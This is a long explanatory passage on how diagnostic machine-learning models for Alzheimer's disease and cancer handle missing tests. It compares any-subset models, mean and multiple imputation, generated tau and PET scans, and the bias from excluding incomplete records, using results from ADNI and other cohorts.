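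Their model, PRA-PoE, sorted people into the same three groups as MREF-AD. Its accuracy averaged 63.9% over the 15 combinations, compared with 60.6% for the best of seven rival models. The paper describes this 3.3-point gain as a 5.4% relative improvement. When the researchers removed the component that aligns the representations of different combinations, the average fell by about three points. This supports their view that mismatched patterns cause some of the errors. But they did not train a version on the same patterns as the test set, so the total loss of accuracy from the mismatch is unknown.

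The loss of accuracy depended mainly on whether the clinical table was available. The table includes age, education, APOE status, the Mini-Mental State Examination and two summary scores for memory and executive function. Accuracy was 65.3% with the table alone, about seven points lower than the 72.1% with the table and all three scans. With the table and MRI, it was 68.7%.

Removing the table lowered average accuracy by about 12 points. Across the seven possible combinations of the three scans, accuracy averaged 70.0% with the table and about 57.6% without it. The 57.6% is inferred from the published averages, including the average over all 15 combinations of scans and table. If the test set had the same mix of diagnoses as the whole dataset, calling everyone mildly impaired would score 44%.

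ShaSpec, a rival model, was sometimes less accurate when it had more data. Its accuracy was 67.9% with the clinical table alone and 60.7% with the table and all three scans. Its score with the table alone was also higher than PRA-PoE's, though that score varied a lot between training runs.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on OASIS-3, a cohort from Washington University in St. Louis, where PRA-PoE only had to distinguish normal cognition from Alzheimer's disease. Its accuracy was 90.4% with the clinical table alone and 93.6% with all the inputs. About 80% of the cohort was cognitively normal, so calling everyone normal would be about 80% accurate. The average F1 for detecting Alzheimer's disease was lower, at 64.3%. The test set had only 104 patients, so one person changes the accuracy by about one percentage point.

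### Removing the scores that define the diagnosis

An and Jang excluded the Mini-Mental State Examination, the Clinical Dementia Rating and similar scores from their ADNI experiment. They used four modalities: clinical records (medical history, neurological examination, demographics, medication and vital signs), MRI, biospecimens (spinal fluid results and APOE genotype), and a panel of other genetic variants. They tested all 15 combinations of these modalities on the same 200 patients with complete data.

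With all four modalities, their model, CoPoE, had an AUROC of 0.858 for separating the same three diagnostic groups.

| Modality | AUROC when it is hidden | AUROC when it is the only one left |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical record | 0.847 | 0.708 |
| Genetic variants | 0.842 | 0.676 |
| Spinal fluid results and APOE | 0.828 | 0.720 |
| MRI | 0.795 | 0.699 |

Hiding one modality lowered performance by 0.01 to 0.06, and hiding three lowered it by 0.14 to 0.18. Spinal fluid results and APOE were the best single modality, but hiding MRI lowered performance the most. The loss from hiding a test depends on how well the remaining tests can replace it, and here the others were poor substitutes for MRI's direct measure of brain shrinkage.

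Hiding genetic variants reduced performance only slightly, but this result doesn't measure the effect of hiding APOE genotype, which belonged to the biospecimen group and so remained available. For patients like the woman, who has neither a spinal fluid test nor a genotype, the biospecimen row is the relevant one.

An and Jang compared their method, CoPoE, with eight others on the same patients and the same encoded data. CoPoE had the best average over the 15 combinations, 0.778. ShaSpec came second with 0.760, and PRA-PoE scored 0.757. ShaSpec beat MoE-Retriever by more than three points, but was well behind it in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The two teams used different inputs and training procedures, and each found its own method best, so neither ranking is a reliable guide to which design loses the least performance when tests are missing.

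Five of the eight competing methods scored higher without the genetic variants than with all four modalities. Most of these differences were small, but one method, MUSE, scored 0.808 without the variants and 0.767 with them.

The reported margins on the average scores also understate the uncertainty. They reflect how results varied across five training runs on the same 200 test patients, about 29 of whom had Alzheimer's disease. Testing on a different 200 people could change the scores more than another training run would.

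### Why the losses are often small

Kamalov's losses were small partly because the model always had the cognitive scores, which predict decline well and also help clinicians decide who has dementia. One neurologist who rated cases for Xue and colleagues said that a score of 9 or more on the Functional Activities Questionnaire usually supported a diagnosis of dementia, while 4 to 8 fitted mild cognitive impairment if the patient's test scores had declined. The neurologist added that people with dementia would typically have two or more cognitive scores at least two standard deviations below the average for their age, education and sex.

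A model that receives such scores can reproduce much of the diagnosis without a scan. Researchers disagree about which scores to remove. *Cascaded Multi-Modal Mixing Transformers for Alzheimer's Disease Classification with Incomplete Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early transformer that could run on different combinations of missing data without retraining. Its 13 inputs included the Clinical Dementia Rating and the Mini-Mental State Examination. *MEMOIR-VLM* (Gidwani, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) removed the Clinical Dementia Rating because it revealed the diagnosis, but kept the Mini-Mental State Examination and three other cognitive scores. An and Jang removed all of these scores.

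The overlap is less direct in Kamalov's task, because the model uses scores from the first visit to predict a diagnosis up to three years later. But a person who starts close to the threshold for dementia needs only a small decline to cross it, so the first scores help predict the later diagnosis even if they provide little information about the underlying disease.

Other tests can also stand in for a hidden one. Amyloid PET and spinal fluid amyloid measure the same protein, so a model may still have one when the other is hidden. Kamalov's 15 patterns include four that hide PET and keep spinal fluid results, and four that do the reverse. The woman has neither, so we can learn little about her case from these patterns.

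A second test by An and Jang shows most clearly how the choice of outcome affects the results. They used their model to predict whether a PET scan would show amyloid, a biological measurement that is not defined by cognition. PET results served only as the correct answers, never as inputs. Among the 114 test patients with an amyloid result, the AUROC was 0.918 when the model had spinal fluid results and APOE, and 0.689 when the researchers hid them. Hiding the same data lowered the AUROC for the clinical diagnosis by only 0.03.

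Whether a biomarker is needed therefore depends on the question. The woman's cognitive scores and MRI may be nearly enough to estimate her risk of a dementia diagnosis. But they may be a poor substitute for the biomarker in determining whether she has amyloid in her brain, which a doctor would need to know before prescribing a drug that targets it.

Kamalov's decision not to hide cognitive scores is reasonable, since almost any clinic can test memory. But the neurologist who worked with Xue and colleagues noted that these scores are harder to interpret in people who have little schooling or take the test in a second language. Biomarkers might matter more for these patients, and an average over ADNI volunteers, who are mostly well educated, would not show this.

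### What complete patients can't show

Experiments like these include only patients who had every test, and these patients can differ from the rest. Kamalov's 307 participants had all agreed to both a PET scan and a lumbar puncture and came from the later phases of ADNI. About 30% of them developed dementia within three years, compared with 47% of the 456 participants with incomplete records.

A model could therefore lose little AUROC in the experiment and still perform worse on patients whose data are really missing, because those patients differ in age, severity or other ways. An average risk learned from patients with complete data would be too low for them. Hiding PET from more of the 307 patients would not reveal this error, because the patients would be the same.

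Because the researchers chose which tests to hide, clinicians' testing habits could not help or hurt the indicator models' performance. This may be one reason the five strategies performed so similarly, and their ranking may be different in a clinic.

Kamalov compared 60 people whose data had natural gaps to patients with complete data who had the same tests hidden, and found close agreement. The comparison covered the explanations that language models wrote from the predictions, but not the accuracy of the predictions.

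Tests on outside cohorts have gaps that occurred naturally, but they make it hard to tell why accuracy drops. Gidwani and colleagues built a model that uses ordinary MRI, diffusion MRI (a scan that shows the condition of the brain's wiring) and clinical scores. On ADNI, it separated normal cognition from dementia with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy in each group) of 91.3%. On OASIS-3, where it had no diffusion MRI for anyone, its balanced accuracy was 78.7%.

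The missing scan may explain little of that difference. Only 38% of the ADNI test patients had diffusion MRI, so the 91.3% was measured mostly on patients who also lacked it. The OASIS-3 task was also harder, because the model had to separate normal cognition from any impairment, including mild impairment. To measure the effect of the scan alone, the researchers would have to hide it from the model for the 179 ADNI test patients who had it, and the result would apply only to similar patients.

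## Experiments that fill in missing values and scans

When Kamalov hid tests from ADNI participants' records, filling the gaps with averages or multiple imputation worked almost as well as training a model to work without those tests. The filled-in values were numbers, such as an amyloid level or the volume of a brain structure. Other researchers have generated whole brain scans to see whether a more detailed substitute works better.

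### How the procedures work

Mean imputation is the easiest procedure to use, because a clinic needs only the stored averages of the training patients.

Multiple imputation by chained equations, or MICE, uses a patient's other results. Suppose a dataset contains memory scores, hippocampal volumes and spinal fluid tau levels, all with gaps. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fill every gap with a provisional value, such as the average.
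2. Remove the provisional values for one measurement, say tau. Fit a regression that predicts tau from the other two, using the people who have a tau result.
3. For each person without a tau result, draw a random value from the range that the regression makes plausible.
4. Do the same for the other measurements, using the latest filled-in values as predictors, and repeat the cycle several times.
5. Run the whole procedure again with new random draws to produce several complete datasets.
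6. Train a model on each dataset and average the models' predictions.

The random draws keep the filled-in values as varied as real ones. Suppose the regression predicts 40 centiloids of amyloid for a patient, and five draws give 12, 31, 44, 58 and 75. If the diagnostic model estimates the risk at these values as 15%, 20%, 30%, 45% and 60%, the average is 34%. Filling in 40 alone would give about 27%.

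To use MICE on a new patient, a clinic needs the patient's recorded results, a saved regression for every measurement that might be missing, and all the diagnostic models.

Image generation replaces the regressions with a neural network that turns one type of scan into another. Developers train it on people who had both. In the simplest version, the network reads, say, an FDG-PET scan and outputs an image, and training reduces the squared difference between that image and the person's real tau scan. Diffusion models take a less direct route:

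1. Take a real PET image and add a random amount of noise.
2. Give the network the noisy image, the noise level and the same person's MRI scan, and train it to predict the noise.
3. To generate an image for someone else, start from pure noise and that person's MRI scan, and remove the predicted noise in small steps.

Different starting noise gives different images for the same person, so one generated scan is a single random draw, like one of the five amyloid values above. To use the generator, the clinic needs a real source scan prepared in the same way as the training scans. A generator that takes FDG-PET as input can't be used for a patient who has had only an MRI. If developers generate scans only for training, the clinic doesn't need the generator, but the diagnostic model still has to work without the patient's missing scan.

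### Closer estimates and better diagnoses

Wan and colleagues compared several ways of filling gaps in the data while using the same diagnostic model, which sorts ADNI participants into normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. They tried mean imputation, MICE with five datasets, and expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between filling the gaps and re-estimating the averages and correlations in the data. The genetic data alone had 387,639 variables, so for MICE and EM they first compressed each modality to 64 summary numbers.

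| What replaced a missing modality | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros inside the network | 63.7% | 62.8% | 0.795 |
| Training average | 64.1% | 62.4% | 0.805 |
| EM | 60.2% | 60.1% | 0.786 |
| MICE | 62.5% | 61.7% | 0.788 |
| Vector generated inside the network | 65.7% | 64.6% | 0.811 |

The two elaborate statistical methods did worse than filling the gaps with the average, or even with zeros. The researchers' own generator scored highest, but it beat the average by 2.2 points in macro-F1, which is about as much as scores varied between training runs. The test set had only 318 people.

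In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues trained one version of the generator to match the direction of the original vector and another to match every number in it. The second version reproduced the original more closely but lowered macro-F1 from 64.6% to 61.7%. A close copy also reproduces details that have nothing to do with the diagnosis, so closeness to the original is a poor basis for choosing a method.

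In *OPTIMUS*, Schneuwly Diaz, Vu and colleagues (2025) fill in missing values in ADNI data from 1,205 people. The data cover the thickness of 200 regions of the cortex, the activity of 54 genes in blood, three spinal fluid measurements and APOE genotype. They try several imputation methods separately on each modality and keep the one whose filled-in values are distributed most like the recorded ones. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

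This rule avoids the most obvious fault of mean imputation, which gives every untested patient the same value. But the filled-in values can match the distribution and still be wrong for individual patients. If half of the tested patients have amyloid, a coin flip for each untested patient would match the distribution almost perfectly and contain no information about any of them. The rule also assumes that untested patients resemble tested ones. If most untested patients have amyloid, a method that fills in the correct values would look worse than the coin flips.

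Spinal fluid measurements are probably hard to estimate in this dataset. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues found strong correlations between measurements of the same modality but weaker ones between modalities, and a patient with no spinal fluid sample has only other modalities to estimate from. Their model predicts scores for memory, language, executive function and visuospatial ability, so the study doesn't test diagnosis directly.

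### A placeholder and a mask in cancer survival

Mendes and colleagues compared attention masking with what they call imputation, in transformers that predict survival in lung and kidney cancer. Their imputation gives the network a fixed, meaningless value as input instead of an estimate of the missing result, so the comparison doesn't test MICE or generated scans. The task is also prognosis, since all the patients already had a cancer diagnosis.

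With every modality included and only the naturally occurring gaps in the data, masking had an AUROC of 0.722 in lung cancer and 0.850 in kidney cancer, compared with 0.716 and 0.801 for the placeholder. The researchers then hid tumour staging (the cancer's size and spread) from every test patient without retraining the models. The table shows balanced accuracy before and after.

| Cohort and data | Masking, natural gaps | Placeholder, natural gaps | Masking, staging hidden | Placeholder, staging hidden |
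|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, clinical data only | 61.6% | 66.0% | 60.7% | 57.2% |
| Lung, all data | 68.3% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| Kidney, clinical data only | 81.3% | 79.1% | 60.2% | 58.3% |
| Kidney, all data | 81.2% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 67.8% |

With staging hidden and all other data available, masking scored 3.2 points higher in lung cancer and 0.75 points lower in kidney cancer. The kidney difference means little because the results varied by eight or nine points between test groups. In another test on kidney patients, the researchers hid clinical features at random, and masking did better at every level of missing data.

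In the first row, the placeholder was 4.4 points better than masking when the gaps were natural, but it lost 8.7 points when staging was removed, compared with 0.9 for masking. Mendes and colleagues suggest that a network given the placeholder may learn from the pattern of missing data. If so, hiding staging for every patient would mislead the network, because the placeholder would no longer indicate the kind of patient who lacked staging in training. For one lung patient with no recorded stage, the placeholder model still gave high attention to the stage input, while the masked model relied more on the microscope slides.

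### Tau scans made from other scans

Tau PET shows where tangles have formed in the brain, but few clinics offer it. Lee, Burkett and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks at the Mayo Clinic to generate a tau scan from FDG-PET, amyloid PET or MRI (*Synthesizing images of tau pathology from cross-modal neuroimaging using deep learning*). They used data from 1,192 people who had all four scans and tested each network on people left out of its training.

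They measured how closely the generated scans matched the real ones, then classified people by the average tau signal in a set of mainly temporal-lobe regions. For comparison, they classified the same people by the source scan's value in those regions (glucose use, amyloid level or cortical thickness).

| Source scan | Correlation with real tau signal | Average error | Detecting a positive tau scan, against the source scan | Separating Alzheimer's from normal cognition, against the source scan |
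|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDG-PET | 0.79 | 8.2% | Better at three of four cut-offs | Better |
| Amyloid PET | 0.41 to 0.76, by region | About 7% to 11% | No significant difference | Better |
| MRI | 0.62 | 10.2% | No significant difference | No gain reported |

All three kinds of generated scan scored above 0.9 on a structural similarity index, which compares patterns of brightness in two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The MRI version looked much like a real tau scan but was no better than cortical thickness at detecting tau. High scores are easy to get because all brains have a similar shape.

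The average errors are also large compared with the differences that matter in early disease. The median tau signal was 1.18 in cognitively normal people, 1.24 in people with mild impairment and 1.91 in people with Alzheimer's disease. An error of 8% is larger than the gap between the first two groups, but much smaller than the gap between the first and the last.

The FDG version may have succeeded by extracting information that was already in the FDG-PET scan, which would be consistent with the principle that a generated scan adds no information about the patient. The network used the whole scan, while the measure it was compared with was a single average from that scan. When Lee and colleagues blanked out parts of the input, they found that the FDG network depended heavily on the frontal lobe and the sensorimotor cortex, which are outside the regions in that average. Training a network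 to predict tau status directly from FDG-PET would show whether the intermediate image contributes anything.

The tau scans generated from FDG-PET separated Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition better than real tau scans did, but real tau scans were better at telling Alzheimer's disease from dementia with Lewy bodies. Glucose use falls as brain cells are damaged, and the generated scans probably carry some of that signal too, so their advantage doesn't mean they show tau more accurately.

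Conversion can also lose information. Among cognitively normal people, converting amyloid PET scans into tau scans made it harder to identify those with raised amyloid. This is partly because the study used the amyloid scan itself to define raised amyloid.

Thirteen of Lee and colleagues' participants had autopsy results and a tau scan within three years of death. The tau signal generated from FDG-PET correlated with the autopsy stage of tau disease (0.78) about as well as the real tau scan did. The FDG-PET average had a weaker correlation that was not statistically significant. In 288 ADNI participants, the FDG version was less accurate than at the Mayo Clinic but still better than the FDG-PET average at all four cut-offs. The MRI version failed in ADNI, with correlations below 0.2 in most brain regions.

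*Correlation and Interchangeability of Amyloid, Tau, and Glucose Metabolism PET*, a review by Balot, Vandenberghe and colleagues (2025), reports a median AUROC of 0.83 across 12 studies that inferred amyloid or tau status from FDG-PET, with or without a generated image. The review also covers synthetic FDG-PET, including a network that converted the first minutes of an amyloid scan into an FDG-like image. The converted images had a structural similarity of 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the unconverted images. The studies that generated FDG-PET had fewer than 170 people each, all on the Alzheimer's continuum, and none used an outside test group.

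The first minutes of an amyloid PET scan are useful without any conversion, because the tracer's arrival reflects blood flow, which closely tracks glucose use. One classifier that Balot and colleagues describe had an AUROC of 0.837 with amyloid PET and FDG-PET, and 0.843 when early images from the amyloid scan replaced FDG-PET. A clinic that already plans an amyloid scan could record the early minutes and get a real measurement instead of a generated one.

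### Generated scans for training only

Zedda, Loddo and Di Ruberto, in *Foundation models meet multimodal neuroimaging* (2026), used generated scans to enlarge the training set. They had MRI, diffusion MRI or PET scans from 1,841 ADNI participants, many of whom lacked one or two of the three types. They generated the missing scans with diffusion models and tested the diagnostic models only on real scans. They trained a separate set of generators for each of five data splits, so that no generator was trained on scans from its split's test patients.

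They first checked how much diagnostic information the generated scans contained by training classifiers only on those scans and testing how well they distinguished Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition on real scans. The table gives the best F1 for each scan type alongside two measures of image quality. The Fréchet distance compares generated images as a group with real ones, and a lower distance is better.

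| Scan | Structural similarity | Fréchet distance | F1, trained on real scans | F1, trained on generated scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 0.13–0.22 | 26–41 | 70.9% | 56.3% |
| Diffusion MRI | 0.38–0.53 | 45–94 | 67.7% | 50.8% |
| PET | 0.20–0.26 | 46–53 | 81.7% | 39.3% |

Diagnostic performance fell the most with generated PET scans. The classifier that used them did worse than the weakest model trained on real scans, which scored 43%. Generated diffusion MRI scans had the highest structural similarity to real scans but were less useful for diagnosis than generated MRI scans.

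In the main experiment, models trained on a mix of real and generated scans. For models that combined scans with a transformer, the effect of the generated scans depended on which scans the models used. Without generated scans, the models used a learned placeholder for each missing scan.

| Scans in the model | F1, three diagnoses: without → with generated scans | F1, Alzheimer's or normal: without → with generated scans |
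|---|---|---|
| PET | 44.3% → 56.4% | 76.4% → 75.9% |
| MRI and PET | 50.1% → 44.1% | 71.4% → 78.1% |
| Diffusion MRI and PET | 54.9% → 54.4% | 74.1% → 64.0% |
| One view of all three | 51.2% → 49.4% | 77.1% → 72.9% |
| Three views of all three | 54.2% → 53.5% | 78.4% → 75.0% |

Only two of the ten scores improved. The 12-point gain for PET alone is less impressive because a simpler model that averaged the image features had already reached 53.4% without generated scans. For that simpler type of model, generated scans lowered the Alzheimer's-or-normal score by 9 to 21 points in all five combinations.

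Generating scans appeared to help more when the models also used demographic and cognitive data. With those data, it raised the score for telling Alzheimer's from normal in four of the five combinations and gave the study's best three-diagnosis score, 57.8%. But the best Alzheimer's-or-normal score, 86.9%, came from a network that used whole PET volumes with no generated scans or other data, while the other models read only the middle slice in each direction.

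Zedda and colleagues suggest that generated scans do harm mainly when used alongside real ones, and recommend them only for people who lack the real scan. Their test of this is inconclusive. Restricting generated scans this way raised the score from 71.8% to 72.2% at one setting but lowered it from 70.6% to 70.1% at another, while using no generated scans gave 76.4%.

They also tried filling each gap with the average features of similar patients, and describe this as consistently worse than generation. That holds for most of the transformer models, but for the simpler models, averaging gave a better score for distinguishing Alzheimer's from normal in all five combinations.

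### The case for and against generating scans

Generated scans are meant to enlarge training sets beyond the people who had every scan. Zedda and colleagues tested this most directly, and the gains were mostly limited to models centred on PET, the scan with the most real examples. Results were poorer where generated scans outnumbered real ones, as with MRI. This limits the method's value, since clinics would most want to generate the scans that few patients have. In the lung cancer data that Mendes and colleagues used, 71 of 1,365 patients had a CT scan, so a generator would have to learn from those 71. Any-subset models can also train on incomplete records, so the useful comparison is with those models, not with leaving out patients with missing data.

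Generating missing data could also let a clinic keep using a model that requires complete data. Kamalov's mean imputation is a simple way to do this and worked fairly well. Lee and colleagues came closest to testing this approach with whole images when they applied a standard measure for real tau scans to generated ones. The measure worked on scans generated from FDG-PET but not on those generated from MRI. Zedda and colleagues did not give their diagnostic models generated scans at test time, and they advise against using generated scans in place of real ones.

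Critics worry that a generator will invent findings. It produces what usually accompanies the source scan in its training data, which may be wrong for an unusual patient. Lee and colleagues found slightly larger errors in the temporal region for frontotemporal dementia and in the parietal region for dementia with Lewy bodies than for Alzheimer's disease. Each disease typically lowers glucose use in the region where its errors were larger. The generator may therefore have treated lower glucose use as a sign of tau, but an average error doesn't show whether it added tau or left it out.

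Zedda and colleagues looked for bias by comparing structural similarity across diagnoses, and found it about the same for normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. This is weak evidence against bias, because a generator that produced nearly the same brain for everyone could pass the same test while erasing the signs of disease.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-driven Missing-Modality Learning for Robust Medical Diagnosis with Image-Tabular Data*, argue that generating images takes a lot of computing and adds artefacts that can interfere with diagnosis, so they fill in the network's internal features instead. On skin, eye and brain tumour datasets, their method raised average AUROC by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points over the best earlier methods, close to Rheude and colleagues' one-point margin.

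The other worry is that a model may be overconfident when it treats a generated scan as real. The design by Wan and colleagues marks generated data and gives them less weight. When they hid the genetic data of people who had it, the share of the prediction credited to genetics fell from 27.5% to 16.8%. Removing the markers and reliability scores lowered macro-F1 by only 0.6 points, but F1 doesn't measure calibration, and neither do most of the scores in these experiments with generated data. Kamalov's good calibration results for mean and multiple imputation came from tabular data with test results hidden at random, not from generated scans.

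The woman at the memory clinic has only an MRI scan, which a generator could turn into a realistic tau scan. In the Mayo Clinic data, generated tau scans were no better than cortical thickness at detecting tau, and on ADNI's scans they bore little relation to the real tau signal in most of the brain. Her neurologist might still find the generated scan more persuasive than a table of cortical thicknesses.

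## What excluding incomplete records does to the results

Developers can leave out people with missing test results instead of filling in the missing values. If they do this in training, the model has fewer people to learn from, and those people may be unusual. If they do it in testing, the score applies only to people who had every test. Finished software may also give no result for a patient with missing tests, which leaves her doctor without an estimate. Researchers often exclude the same people from training and testing, so a single accuracy figure can't show how much each exclusion affected the results.

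### From 1,566 people to 307

The data Kamalov took from ADNI began with 1,566 people who had mild cognitive impairment at enrolment. Each requirement reduced the number.

| Requirement | People left | Developed dementia within 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cognitive impairment at enrolment | 1,566 | At least 310 |
| Known outcome | 774 | 310 (40%) |
| Cognitive scores and demographics | 763 | 305 (40%) |
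| All six modalities | 307 | 91 (30%) |

The largest loss came when Kamalov excluded 715 people who left the study before 36 months without a dementia diagnosis, along with 77 who had returned to normal cognition. These exclusions were unrelated to missing tests.

Excluding the dropouts raises the apparent risk, because someone who develops dementia after a year and then leaves the study counts as a case, while someone who stays stable for two years and then leaves isn't counted. If none of the 715 dropouts developed dementia in time, the true rate among all 1,566 people was 20%, half the rate among those with a known outcome. Kamalov planned to repeat the analysis on that assumption but did not. Leaving out the 77 people who recovered is also unrealistic, because clinicians can't know at the visit who will recover.

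Requiring cognitive scores and demographics removed only 11 people and left the rate unchanged. Requiring every modality removed the 456 people with gaps, who were at higher risk, so the rate fell to 30%.

The 307 people are a narrow group, all from ADNI's later phases. All had MRI on 3-tesla scanners, so the results don't show how well the model would work on images from the weaker 1.5-tesla machines that many hospitals use. Their amyloid scans used either florbetapir (268 people) or florbetaben (39) as the tracer.

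ADNI's sample is already selective before researchers exclude incomplete records. Vermeulen, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models*, note that 87% of its participants are white and 85% have higher education. ADNI also excluded people with other illnesses known to cause dementia.

### Which patients exclusion removes

Choe compared the main Alzheimer's tests in 2,430 ADNI participants, 547 of whom progressed to Alzheimer's disease within 24 months. The paper reports how many people had each result, separately for those who did and didn't progress, so we can calculate the rate of progression among people with and without each test.

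| Test | Progressed, among people with the result | Progressed, among people without it |
|---|---|---|
| APOE genotype | 24% of 2,213 | 6% of 217 |
| Hippocampal volume from MRI | 22% of 2,081 | 26% of 349 |
| Spinal fluid amyloid | 31% of 1,023 | 16% of 1,407 |
| FDG-PET | 25% of 1,515 | 19% of 915 |
| Amyloid PET | 19% of 1,133 | 26% of 1,297 |

Excluding incomplete records can raise or lower the rate of progression in the data, depending on which test the developer requires. Requiring spinal fluid amyloid would raise the rate from 23% in the whole cohort to 31%, and requiring amyloid PET would lower it to 19%. A model trained on either group would learn the wrong average risk for everyone else.

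These figures need some caution because Choe's group may include people with normal cognition. Choe describes all 2,430 people as having mild cognitive impairment at the start, but Kamalov found only 1,566 such people in ADNI, including those with no follow-up. The people in Choe's group who didn't progress averaged 28.2 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, which is also consistent with some of them having normal cognition.

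Excluding incomplete hospital records tends to remove healthier people. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (2025) points out that staff often measure a value more frequently when it is abnormal or they expect it to be. Dropping patients without the measurement then leaves a group sicker than the hospital's patients as a whole.

### What the extra tests add

Choe trained the same type of model, which combines many decision trees, on seven sets of inputs, all of which included age and sex. The software replaced each missing value with the median among the training patients, so each analysis included all 2,430 people.

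| Data added to age and sex | AUROC | People with all of these data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.556 | 99.8% |
| APOE genotype | 0.692 | 91.1% |
| Spinal fluid | 0.729 | 41.9% |
| PET | 0.783 | 39.8% |
| MRI | 0.836 | At most 84.4% |
| Cognitive tests | 0.918 | 99.3% |
| All five | 0.933 | 20.5% |

Cognitive tests were the strongest single modality by a wide margin, and adding the other four raised their AUROC by only about 0.015. At the thresholds Choe chose, the combined model found about 21 fewer of the 547 people who progressed than the cognitive model did, but raised about 90 fewer false alarms. The cognitive tests' lead would probably be smaller if the cohort included healthy volunteers, because memory tests easily separate them from people close to dementia.

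Choe writes that the combined model's gain required complete data from only a fifth of the participants. But the 0.933 comes from all 2,430 people, with medians replacing missing values, so the model can run on incomplete records. Excluding those records would leave only the fifth with complete data, or 499 people.

The ranking of the individual tests also depends on both how informative each test is and how many people had it. For people without a spinal fluid sample, the spinal fluid model could use only age and sex. PET scored below MRI in the table, but among the 968 people who had both kinds of PET scan, the same PET model scored 0.862. That is higher than MRI's 0.836, though the two scores come from different groups of people.

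### Separating training from testing

Choe also scored three of the models on complete records alone, then retrained them on those records, so the effects of excluding incomplete records from testing and from training can be measured separately. The first column differs slightly from the figures above because Choe used a single five-way split of the data here.

| Model | Trained and tested on everyone | Trained on everyone, tested on complete records | Trained and tested on complete records |
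|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fluid | 0.719 | 0.758 | 0.770 |
| PET | 0.785 | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| All five modalities | 0.933 | 0.940 | 0.943 |

The first two columns differ only in which patients are in the test set. Excluding patients with missing data raised AUROC by 0.077 for PET and 0.039 for spinal fluid. Choe suggests that people with complete data differ from the rest. Much of the increase may simply be because the second column excludes people whose main test is missing, and the model performs worse on them.

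The last two columns differ only in the training records. Discarding 58% to 79% of those records made almost no difference to the scores. The models trained on complete records scored slightly higher, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The discarded records may have been of little use to the PET model in particular, since most of them had a median in place of at least one of the scans it uses.

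If Choe had excluded incomplete records throughout, the paper would have reported an AUROC of 0.863 for PET instead of 0.785. The higher figure is correct for people who had both scans, but 60% of the cohort did not have both.

### Training on fewer records

Fürböck and colleagues found that excluding incomplete records from training did more harm. They trained models to predict whether people with brain tumours would survive for less than 10 months, 10 to 15 months or longer. They started with 177 people who had all four types of MRI scan and deleted one scan at random from some of them. They compared a model trained only on the remaining complete records with three methods that use every record: the hypernetwork described earlier, channel dropout (modality dropout with zeros in place of the hidden scans), and feature imputation, which estimates a missing scan's features inside the network.

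The scores are balanced accuracy, where guessing gives about 0.33.

| Complete training records | Complete records only | Channel dropout | Feature imputation | Hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 25% | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

When three-quarters of the records were complete, excluding the rest worked as well as the hypernetwork and better than the other two methods. When only a quarter were complete, exclusion left data from about 44 people for training, and the model did only slightly better than guessing.

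Because the researchers deleted scans at random, the people they excluded resembled those they kept. The drop from 0.49 to 0.38 therefore measures the effect of training on fewer people, without any added effect from an unrepresentative sample. The test set had only 36 people, and one more correct answer in its smallest group would raise balanced accuracy by nearly 0.04. Averaging over 30 training runs doesn't remove this uncertainty. The researchers also didn't test the model trained on complete records on patients with missing scans, where it would probably have done worst.

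Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Omics Integration from Incomplete Modalities Significantly Improves Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease*, report a large gain from keeping incomplete records. Their model, MOIRA, separates people with Alzheimer's dementia from people without cognitive impairment using five kinds of molecular data, including gene activity and protein levels. Only 86 of 748 people had all five kinds. MOIRA converts each kind into a vector and takes a weighted average of the vectors available for each person. The data come from brain tissue collected after death, so the model is a research tool and could not diagnose a living patient.

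Earlier researchers had used three of the five kinds of data and included only the 391 people who had all three. MOIRA was 92.0% accurate, and Park and colleagues attribute its lead over earlier models to its use of incomplete records.

| Training data | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds, complete records only | 86.7% | 0.867 |
| Three kinds, all records | 87.5% | 0.876 |
| Five kinds, all records | 92.0% | 0.922 |

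Adding incomplete records while keeping the same three kinds of data raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Adding the other two kinds of data raised it by 4.5 points. The second gain also depended on accepting incomplete records, because a model that required all five kinds could have been trained on only 86 people. Keeping incomplete records therefore helped mainly by letting the researchers use tests that few people had.

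The choice of tests mattered more than the number of records. Accuracy was 81.4% without gene activity tests, even with the other four kinds of test and all the records.

MOIRA's developers also applied it to ADNI, in Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), *Expanding Patient Coverage in Alzheimer's Disease Studies through Robust Multimodal Data Integration*. Of 2,380 people, 1,323 had all four modalities: MRI, clinical data, genetic variants, and a combined group of spinal fluid results and APOE genotype. Including the 1,057 people with incomplete records increased the cohort by 80%, and MOIRA was 91% accurate at distinguishing normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. The abstract gives no accuracy for MOIRA trained on only the 1,323 complete records, so the effect of the extra records on accuracy is unknown.

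The number of people developers exclude depends strongly on how they define a complete record. In this study, 56% of ADNI participants had complete records, compared with 21% in Choe's study, which also required PET scans.

### How often researchers exclude

Reviews of published models show that excluding incomplete records is common and that many papers don't mention missing data. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* (2014) covers 78 studies that tested existing models on new patients. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes* (2025) covers 115 models for women who had diabetes in pregnancy, and *Hypoglycaemia Risk Prediction Models for Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) covers 45 models.

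| Subject of review | Total | No method stated for missing data | Used complete records only | Used multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on new patients, 2014 | 78 | 42 | 50 | 7 |
| Diabetes in pregnancy, 2025 | 115 | 49 | 39 | 18 |
| Low blood sugar, 2026 | 45 | 28 | 4 | 5 |

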